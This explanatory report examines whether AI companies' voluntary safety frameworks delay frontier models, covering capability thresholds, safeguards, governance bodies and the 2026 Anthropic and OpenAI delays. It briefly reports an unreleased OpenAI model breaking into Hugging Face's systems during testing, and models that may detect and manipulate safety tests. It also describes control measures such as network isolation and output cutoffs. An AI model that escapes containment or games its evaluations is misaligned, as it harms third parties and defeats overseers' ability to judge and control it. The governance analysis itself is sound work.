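# Can AI companies' voluntary safety rules delay more powerful systems, and are the delays worth having?

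## Company safety rules, release decisions and what counts as a delay

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI models lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and the protections it must have in place before it trains or releases a model with those abilities. Companies write these rules for themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023, and about a dozen companies now have one.

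Voluntary safety rules can require a company to wait, and in 2026 two leading developers paused or postponed training for safety reasons that they made public. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused part of its training for two weeks in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to a security incident and early evidence that an upcoming model might have critical hacking ability. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

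### The stages of a model's life

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns from a large body of data. This produces the model's weights, the long list of numbers a thief would need to copy it. The company then uses reinforcement learning, setting the model tasks and rewarding it for doing them well. After that, staff use the model internally for coding and research, including research towards the next model. Some models then go into restricted release, where only chosen users get access. General release opens the model to any customer.

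Companies and regulators define a model's life in slightly different ways. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides it into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The European Commission counts a model's life from the start of the large pretraining run and treats everything the company later builds on that run as the same model.

A company can delay a model at several stages of development. Anthropic's six-week delay comes before pretraining. OpenAI's August pause affected reinforcement learning, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reported that the company was also holding back its largest planned training run. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Anthropic had introduced a 14-day wait before it may use a new model internally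 to improve later ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, shows how many occasions for a hold there can be. Under the draft, a company starts assessing risk when pretraining starts. It runs light tests each time effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better methods) doubles, and again after each later phase of training. It also tests before new teams get access, before the model gets new tools, and before the model runs significant internal operations. It does a full assessment before the model goes on the market. If a model could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, the company also checks customers'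 identities before giving them the advanced hacking functions, so those functions have a more restricted release than the rest of the model.

The timing of a hold determines which dangers it postpones. If a company finishes a model but doesn't release it, criminals cannot sign up for it, but somebody can still steal the weights from the company's servers, and the staff may already be using the model to build its successor. A hold before pretraining postpones all of these dangers, but it also leaves safety researchers without the new model to study, so they must work on older ones and hope that the results carry over. OpenAI has been moving its checks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, when outsiders may not know that the model exists.

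### What "voluntary" means

A safety rule is voluntary, or self-regulation, when the company writes it, decides whether it applies to a given model, and can change it without breaking the law. A law, a government order or a government request can also delay a model, and the delay looks much the same from outside. A law binds every company in some class, and a court can enforce it. A government order binds a particular company, which acts illegally if it refuses. A company can legally refuse a government request, but officials usually have ways to punish a refusal, so a delay that follows a request is only partly the company's own choice. A delay forced by a law or an order is not evidence that self-regulation works.

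The line between voluntary and legally required safety rules has blurred. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, but it refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", which leaves the company to choose them. Some companies now keep two documents. OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties in California and Europe, and kept its older Preparedness Framework for, among other things, practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". The new framework applies to models that the company has deployed externally, but only in some cases to models in internal use. A decision to stop training an unreleased model therefore falls mostly under voluntary rules.

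A delay that a company's framework requires is different from one that its executives choose. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), the company's policy had committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks appropriate, whether or not its policy requires a pause (Anthropic, 2026). Nine months after dropping the commitment, it announced a delay. Amodei explained that the company had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend), and said that no safety incident lay behind the decision (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). That reads like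 a choice made by executives, and crediting it to the written policy would take more evidence.

A company can also voluntarily adopt a measure that it wants the law to require. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for legislation and presents Anthropic's own steps as a first move towards following them. One step, which Anthropic took unilaterally, is to bring in embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like that of employees. Amodei now wants Congress to require this of everyone.

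### How safety frameworks spread

Most frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which the company must have stronger protections. One of OpenAI's thresholds is a model that gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the company needs safeguards such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters, monitoring, and protection of the weights against theft. If the safeguards are not ready, the company is supposed to wait, which can delay the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two threshold levels. At "High" the company does not deploy a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and at "Critical" it also needs safeguards during development.

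METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic was the first to adopt it, on 19 September that year. OpenAI followed with a trial version on 18 December, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The UK government also took up the approach in a paper on emerging safety practices, which included a readiness to pause development or deployment if the protections were missing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had frameworks by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies pledged at the summit to publish a framework, and four more joined later.

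The pledge explains most of the growth, which then stopped. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve frameworks in its March edition and twelve in its December edition: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Of the other eight signatories, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on devices. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six that had produced nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

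Of the twelve documents in METR's December count, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six companies had both (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft), and Cohere had neither. The count predates the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, so it overstates how many companies are now committed to stopping.

### Four outcomes that people call a delay

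"Delay" and "pause" can refer to at least four different events. A company may postpone a step. It may keep the release date but give the model only to certain customers, such as banks or security firms, and not to the public. It may interrupt a training run and resume it later. Or it may decide never to build or release the system.

Reporters described Anthropic's November announcement in several of these ways. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described a pause in the release. ABC News' headline, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), described a delay in training. StanislavKrym's title describes pretraining as "paused", which suggests that engineers stopped a run in progress. Amodei wrote that the company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, which postpones the earliest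 stage of the model's development. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out that customers keep every current Claude model. The hold on general release that Eadicicco reported would be a separate event with different effects, because it concerns models that the company has already trained.

One kind of delay can also become another over time. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", a condition that Johnson (2026) put at the top of *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. A conditional release date may become a much longer hold, and a hold with no end date looks the same as a permanent stop until the company lifts it. Amodei argues for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up.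 He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Nominal and effective delay

Nominal delay is the time between the planned date of a step and the date it happens. Outsiders seldom see the plan, which makes the delay hard to measure. Amodei gave the dates by month, with a minimum delay of six weeks. A move from November 1 to January 31 would be a delay of thirteen weeks. Nobody can state the nominal delay until pretraining begins.

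Effective delay is how much later a capability, or the harm it makes possible, arrives because of the hold. Suppose that company A plans to release a model on 1 March that can break into hospital computer systems, but holds it for 60 days, until 30 April. Company B, working to its own schedule, releases a model with the same ability on 31 March. A's hold has moved the date the ability reaches the public from 1 March to 31 March, so the nominal delay is 60 days and the effective delay is 30. If B had released its model in February, the effective delay would have been zero.

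In symbols, let *a* be A's planned date and *a′* its actual date, and let *b* and *b′* be B's date without and with A's hold. Then

effective delay = min(*a′*, *b′*) − min(*a*, *b*).

Counting days from 1 March, the effective delay in the example is min(60, 30) − min(0, 30) = 30 days. B has two dates in the formula because A's hold may change when B releases. B may hurry to take the lead, which shortens the effective delay, or it may wait as well, which lengthens it. The formula assumes that a capability spreads only through release. If a thief copies A's weights on day 10, the harm can begin then.

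The terms *a* and *b* describe what would have happened without the decision being judged, which nobody can observe. But when B's schedule stays the same, the effective delay cannot exceed A's lead over B. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair measure of what Anthropic is giving up, but the same narrow gap limits how long any one company, acting alone, can keep a capability from becoming available.

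### Did the rules slow anything, and was that good?

Whether safety rules caused a delay is a separate question from whether the delay was good. A company's schedule, its documents and its rivals' behaviour provide some evidence about the first. The second depends on what people did with the extra time and what they went without because of the delay.

If the hospitals in the example spent the 30 effective days repairing their systems, the delay may have prevented real harm. If nobody warned them, the same attacks came a month later. In either case, the hospitals' own technicians went without a tool that could have found the flaws, and B took the lead. If B's safeguards are weaker than A's, the ability first reached the public in its more dangerous form. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its pause commitment. Williams and Freund report its view that a company that slows down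 alone may hand the lead to less responsible developers. In November, however, Anthropic judged a six-week delay worthwhile, and Rojas reports that it moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to work such as alignment. This shows that the company is giving up some frontier work to use the time, but not yet what the time has produced.

Safety rules can work without slowing a company down. If a company expects to reach a threshold in the summer and finishes its safeguards in the spring because its framework requires them, it loses no time. The framework has worked as intended, but its effect would not show up in a count of delays.

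To judge a particular delay, then, one has to establish several things in order:

1. what could have caused it, which means the text of the company's rules and the people with the power to act on them;
2. whether a delay happened, and whether safety, a technical problem, commercial timing or a government was the reason;
3. how much effective delay it produced;
4. how rivals responded;
5. what the company and others did with the time;
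6. what people lost while they waited;
7. whether the public gained on balance, compared with what would have happened otherwise.

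## How a written safety framework can stop a model, and where it lets one through

A safety framework stops a model only if the company tests the model, judges that it has crossed a threshold, finds that safeguards are missing, and then halts it. If any of these steps fails, the company goes ahead with the model, often without breaking its own rules.

Much of the public evidence on how the links fail comes from Anthropic. It has published nine versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023 and has explained most of the changes. As of 2 December 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as the latest.

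### The test

A test has to come early enough and draw out what the model can really do. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found small lapses on both counts. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as having it reason step by step, or sampling many answers and keeping the best one. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. Still, weak tests make a model look safer than it is, so the policy may not trigger the new safeguards the model needs.

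Models also keep improving between tests. The first version of the policy therefore asked for a buffer, so that a model would trigger a warning while it was still a sixfold increase in scale away from being dangerous. Anthropic found that it could not predict such a margin with confidence, and relied instead on observation and rough estimates. Version 2.0 also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

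A newer difficulty is that a model may detect that it is being tested. Anthropic declines to guarantee some of the protections in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), partly because AI may increasingly be able "to detect and manipulate testing".

### The judgement that a model has crossed a threshold

Nobody can test directly whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, so companies test for things that are easier to measure. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests the company could run. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but that the tests didn't show it was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

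When test results are inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. From version 2.0 on, Anthropic's staff had to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. If they could not, the company treated the model as though it had crossed. Anthropic could not settle the question for biology, so it put the safeguards in place. If the rule had required safeguards only on proof of danger, the model would have gone through without them on the same test results.

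The burden-of-proof rule was harder to apply to a different ability, speeding up AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that the model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, to avoid relying on that judgement alone.

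The current definition of this threshold shows why the judgement is hard. Under version 3.4, a company's models cross it in either of two ways. They could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, which means that Anthropic observes or expects twice the normal rate of progress and finds it plausible that automated research is a substantial cause. Anthropic gives a worked example of "twice". Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows 3 times and methods become 3 times as efficient, which together give

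3 × 3 = 9 times the effective scale.

Doubling the rate packs two such years into one, so the year would bring

9 × 9 = 81 times.

An 18-fold increase would fall well short. The normal rate is hard to establish because the company has to estimate how fast its research would have gone without much help from AI, and no comparable company still works that way.

Reasonable people can therefore read the same evidence differently. METR had access to unpublished company data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for doubled progress. Zinner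 (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress. A day before the filing, Anthropic's safety documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, since the documentation concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading. A rule that halts "a model that crosses the threshold" would therefore not have halted any model.

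A company can also change the threshold itself. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a team with expert backing to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. It now covers models that can stand in for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a team would otherwise have to recruit, for a weapon whose effects are comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new threshold sets a lower bar for harm but requires the model to be more capable. Anthropic said the change better fits the threat it worries about, which may be right. Whether a model crosses the threshold can still depend on whether the company tests it before or after such a change.

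### The safeguards, and whether they are in place

Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, the rules have to establish which safeguards are missing. The older versions of Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 included stronger protection of the model's weights and filters that block dangerous chemistry and biology. A list like this gives outsiders something to check. Anthropic defined the lower levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, intending to fill them in later.

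The current version calls instead for "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. This works better for new dangers, since a fixed list written in 2023 may be useless for a 2027 model. But it also leaves whoever reads the argument to judge whether it is strong enough. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and would like outside bodies to set the standard eventually. Under OpenAI's rules, the company's leadership can accept or reject its safety advisers' recommendations.

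The company then has to assess the risks at the right time. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report, its main account of dangers and defences, every three to six months rather than with each new model. If it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones, it must publish a discussion at the same time. If it determines that a model kept inside the company poses significant extra risks, it has 30 days to publish a discussion, and by then its staff may have used the model for weeks.

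A safeguard that applies only above a certain level of ability does not cover a model that the company has mistakenly placed below that level. In 2026, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, the model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model because the company had underestimated what it could do.

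### What the rules tell a company to do

Companies made their plainest promise to stop in the commitments they signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the risk below them. But the companies choose the thresholds and write the frameworks that put the promise into practice. In reporting its progress on the summit pledges, OpenAI (2025) pointed to its Preparedness Framework, which it called "a living document".

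OpenAI's framework still has rules that can stop a model. Its High level can block a release but not training. Its Critical level also restricts training, but OpenAI can continue if it believes its safeguards are good enough. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for the first time, because of its hacking ability.

In August OpenAI announced that its framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. By early December it was still using the old version and had not published the new one. On 18 November, however, it published controls for each stage of a model's life. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. Staff can also cut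 off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These stops take effect without anyone first judging how capable the model is, which is the least reliable step in applying a threshold. But someone still has to decide whether to restart the job.

The frameworks of Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI differ a good deal in their wording:

- **Meta.** Its framework of February 2025 called for stopping development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk. If the model gave significant help without making the scenario possible, Meta would not release it. The word "uniquely" matters, because a model that only matches what people can already get elsewhere may not qualify.
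- **Google DeepMind.** In its framework of the same month, a model that had reached a critical capability level could not go on general release until a company body accepted a written case that it was safe. The framework warned that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies took similar ones.
- **xAI.** Its framework of August 2025 used test scores as conditions for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, for example, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test of honesty.

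xAI's numbers are the easiest to check and Meta's scenarios are the closest to the harm that people fear. A model can pass a fixed set of questions and still be dangerous, while a dispute over whether a model "uniquely enables" a catastrophe could go on for months.

### How Anthropic gave up its stop

Until February 2026, Anthropic had one of the strictest rules in the industry. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". This implied that Anthropic would pause whenever those measures were missing.

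Version 3.0 replaced that rule on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave three reasons. First, test results were far more ambiguous than it had expected, which made it harder to persuade others that a danger had arrived. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the highest levels of protection might be impossible for one company to reach alone. On this point Anthropic cited RAND, a research organisation whose top standard for protecting model weights is meant to withstand the best-equipped state hackers. RAND calls that standard "currently not possible" and expects that meeting it will take help from the national security community.

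Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it decided that this would go against the purpose of the policy. It openly changed its promise instead, which is more honest than keeping a rule that sounds strict but requires little.

Some of these reasons support the change better than others. Ambiguous tests make it hard to persuade governments, but a company can handle them in its own decisions by requiring evidence that a model is safe, as Anthropic had done, though it will sometimes delay models unnecessarily. Impossible safeguards are a more serious problem, but Anthropic could still have kept its old promise by not building the model. It was unwilling to risk leaving the lead to less careful developers. The third reason therefore depends on a prediction about rivals, and Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

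The new policy has two columns, one for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do and one for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the industry column, a developer of AI that automates research should be able to argue strongly that neither teams backed by leading states nor any insider, including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by misusing the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic's own column lists ambitious security research projects, complete logs of important development work, checks on how its models behave, better testing of its filters, and Risk Reports with outside review. These measures could take a great deal of work, but none of them requires the company to wait until that work is finished.

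A model can go ahead while there is still a gap between the columns. Anthropic has to discuss the gap in its Risk Reports, whereas the old policy would have required Anthropic to close it. Its goals for closing the gap are in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes these as public goals that it will grade itself on, "not hard commitments".

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has defended the change by arguing that if declaring a threshold crossed means an immediate and expensive halt, everyone at the company has a reason not to declare it. Staff can avoid declaring it without lying, by asking for one more test or reading an unclear result generously. A softer rule, in his view, removes that pressure, so the company can admit sooner that its models have become dangerous.

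The events of November 2026 give some support to the argument that companies are less willing to declare a threshold met when doing so has consequences. Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold based on models it had not yet built, which would have been surprising if the declaration had halted its work. METR's finding about the July models suggests, however, that even this declaration may have come months late. OpenAI's experience counts against the argument, because it placed Astra at Critical while its framework still required safeguards at that level.

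A company can more easily declare that it has crossed a threshold when the declaration has no automatic consequence, but the declaration then has less effect. An outsider who learned on 10 November that Anthropic had crossed a major threshold could not tell from the policy whether anything would stop.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Several frameworks allow a company to lower its safeguards if a competitor has none. The justification is marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. If a rival has released a model without filters that helps people make a biological weapon, a second model with the same ability adds less danger, because anyone who wants the help can already get it. Withholding the second model then has drawbacks and only a small benefit.

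OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's strict policy of 2025 had a similar exception in a footnote, so its promise to wait was conditional even before version 3.0.

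These clauses are reasonable when a single company is considering a single rival, but they work badly when many companies have them. Each company can point to the others and call its own contribution to the risk small, while the total risk keeps rising and the least careful developer ends up setting the standard for everyone. Much also depends on what evidence a clause requires. Outsiders can check whether a rival has already released an ability without safeguards, but a forecast that a rival will probably do so soon is harder to trust when it comes from a company that would like to release its own model.

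Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has no such footnote because comparisons with rivals now appear throughout the document. If the company decides that AI like its own poses a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must explain in its Risk Report how it compares with competitors and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the report needs approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. Anthropic must also say so when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if the marginal risk is small. These rules let readers find out that the company used the argument, which many frameworks do not.

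An appendix to the same version contains what is left of the promise to wait. Anthropic will delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that would meet the threshold for automated research:

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
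| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that strong argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell |

Both conditions are hard to meet. Because the leading American companies are so close together, clear evidence of a safe lead will be rare. In the second situation, a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the duty. The most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and some are more careful than others, fits neither row, and there the policy leaves the decision to the company. Anthropic's six-week delay probably fits neither row either. The company had declared the research threshold met, but the appendix would have required a delay only if Anthropic also had clear evidence that nobody else was close, or strong evidence that every close competitor was safe.

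### The framework as a deadline

Dates show how much a rule can achieve without causing a delay. Let *c* be the date on which a model would be ready for release and *s* the date on which its safeguards are ready. Under a rule that forbids release without safeguards,

delay = max(0, *s* − *c*).

Suppose a model will be ready on 1 June but, with current staffing, the engineers would finish its safeguards on 1 September. Without the rule, the company releases the model in June and people use it without the safeguards for three months. With the rule, managers can see in January that the release would have to wait three months, so they move more people onto the safeguards. If the engineers finish by 1 June, the rule causes no delay and still prevents three months of unprotected use. If they finish on 1 July, the release is delayed by 30 days.

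Anthropic believes this happened with ASL-3. In October 2024 it published plans for four layers of defence, which it was already building: tighter access controls, filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring that looks for threats afterwards, and a procedure for repairing any weakness that users find. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic later wrote that the policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards", in particular more accurate filters, and that the cost to the company was reasonable.

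This account is believable, but it comes from the company that wrote the rule. Anthropic had other reasons to build the filters, since no company wants its product linked to a biological attack. Some competitors built similar filters. Anthropic counts that as a sign of its influence, but it could equally mean that companies would have built them anyway. Better evidence would be internal plans from before and after the rule, with the dates when managers moved staff.

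A company can also meet a safety deadline by weakening the standard it has to meet. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote in its security standard. Of the insiders who might steal model weights, the standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state from the threats it had to protect against. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, which it may have been, and no public evidence shows that the company would otherwise have missed its deadline. But employees with access to the weights are among the most likely ways for a state to get them, so any estimate of how much the framework improved security should subtract the protection this change removed.

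Since February 2026 Anthropic has relied on deadlines that don't trigger a pause if it misses them. One Roadmap goal was to find weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside researchers in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* give a target date of 1 January 2027 and a completion date of 6 October 2026, twelve weeks early. A public goal can therefore lead to real work, but this was a favourable case because Anthropic chose the goal, already had a technical approach in mind, and assessed the result itself. By April it had met two even easier goals: launching a set of security projects and writing an internal report.

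The harder case is when Anthropic is about to miss a goal and has a valuable model to release. Under the old policy, missing the goal would have stopped the launch. Under the new one, the company has to report the failure, and it has promised to try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't reach it. Managers who care about the company's reputation will feel pressure to meet the goal, but much less than if missing it kept them from selling the model.

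### A checklist for reading a framework

1. **Version.** Find the text in force on the day of the decision, and compare it with the one before. Look in the footnotes and definitions as well as the main rules.
2. **Timing.** Does the company have to test before training continues, before staff use the model, or only before release?
3. **Unclear results.** If the tests settle nothing, does the company treat the model as over the threshold or under it?
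4. **Safeguards.** Could an outsider check whether they are in place? If the company needs only a good argument, who has to be convinced?
5. **The verb.** "Will not deploy" is a stop. "May pause", "aims to" and "recommends" are not. Check whether the stop covers training and internal use.
6. **Rivals.** Can the company relax its rules because of what a competitor has done, or might do? Does it have to tell the public?
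7. **Changes.** Who can rewrite the rule, and could they do it after learning that a model will break it?

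## Who inside a company can hold a model back

Someone has to apply a safety rule, usually to a model that colleagues have spent months building and want to release. At the leading companies, the chief executive and other senior managers make most decisions about whether to hold a model back. Safety groups advise them, and a board can sometimes overrule them. Employees and outside evaluators have less formal power, though they can make a launch embarrassing or hard to staff.

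### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

OpenAI describes its Safety Advisory Group as made up of company leaders from different departments. The group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members and can reject their advice. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, recommends that OpenAI abolish the power to reject the group's advice.

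The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can do more than advise. The Decoder reported that it became an independent oversight body in 2024, led by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were a technology executive, a retired general and a former Sony executive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee that year.

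The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. OpenAI needed the agreement of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who made Kolter's oversight a key part of the deal, according to Fortune (2025). The committee now belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. It can require protective measures, up to halting a model's release. On questions of safety or security, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

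Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that monitor the agreements, doubts that the committee is equipped for this work. Its members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have their own staff. Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sits on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name a second director who serves only the nonprofit, but had not done so by September.

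Outsiders also can't tell whether Kolter's committee could stop a training run. The agreements explicitly mention halting releases. They also give the committee a right of approval over the company's actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines those words.

In November 2026 OpenAI published an account of the safety reviews it requires, each of which covers both the model and its safeguards. One review comes before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it is released to the public. A model that staff use for ordinary work can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal Slack messages. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how the model behaves. Before public release it adds more safety tests,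 automated attacks on the model and, for the most capable models, testing by outsiders. It also reviews the warnings its monitoring raised while staff were using the model.

日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at each stage and that the board committee oversees the process. If the group's check is optional, some models can presumably move on without it.

Both bodies also depend on the employees who run the tests. Lopatto and Field (2026), covering a trial at which Kolter testified in May, report that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, including a preparedness team that dealt with the company's framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI broke up this team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff elsewhere. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says the leaders responsible for each kind of danger report to its head of safety,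 Saachi Jain. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives both accounts and makes a fair case that, under the new arrangement, risk experts who sit with the engineers may be harder to ignore than a separate team writing assessments. But these experts also share the engineers' deadlines, and outsiders no longer know whose job it is to object.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

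Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the company's policy. Under the 2025 version, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model was far enough from a threshold and whether to deploy it, and they shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer was therefore helping to decide whether to hold back a model while working for the company that wanted to launch it.

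The trustees are more independent. When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it chose people with no financial stake in the company and arranged for them to pick their own successors and, over time, to elect most of the board. They can replace directors who neglect safety, but that is a slow way to stop a particular model. Like the board, they need to approve a Risk Report only when its case rests on marginal risk. Williams and Freund suggested that the company could also have required the board to sign off on every model above a set capability level.

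Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with staff who have ordinary clearance, so many employees can compare what the company knows with what it publishes. Once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company has followed its main procedures. A yearly check can expose a broken rule, but often only after the model has gone on sale.

At Google DeepMind, internal councils can approve the plan for a model that has set off a warning. The company's February 2025 framework names three that may review such a plan: the AGI Safety Council (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking), the Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at Google. Senior executives lead the first two. On paper, the councils have more power than OpenAI's advisers, who only recommend. But they are part of the company whose products they judge, and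 Google has published little about what evidence they see or how often they disagree with a product team.

### Has anyone ever said no?

One way for an outsider to test any of these bodies is to ask whether it has ever refused to let a model go ahead, and what happened next. In late 2025 Kolter declined to say whether his committee had ever used its power, UNB reported. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more information had several times held up a model before final review. He said the company had not pushed back.

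This is good evidence that the committee can delay a release, but weak evidence of how much pressure to release it can withstand, because the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. A company can easily accept an extra week for a product that is already late, but refusing to release a finished model just before a rival's launch would be a much harder test.

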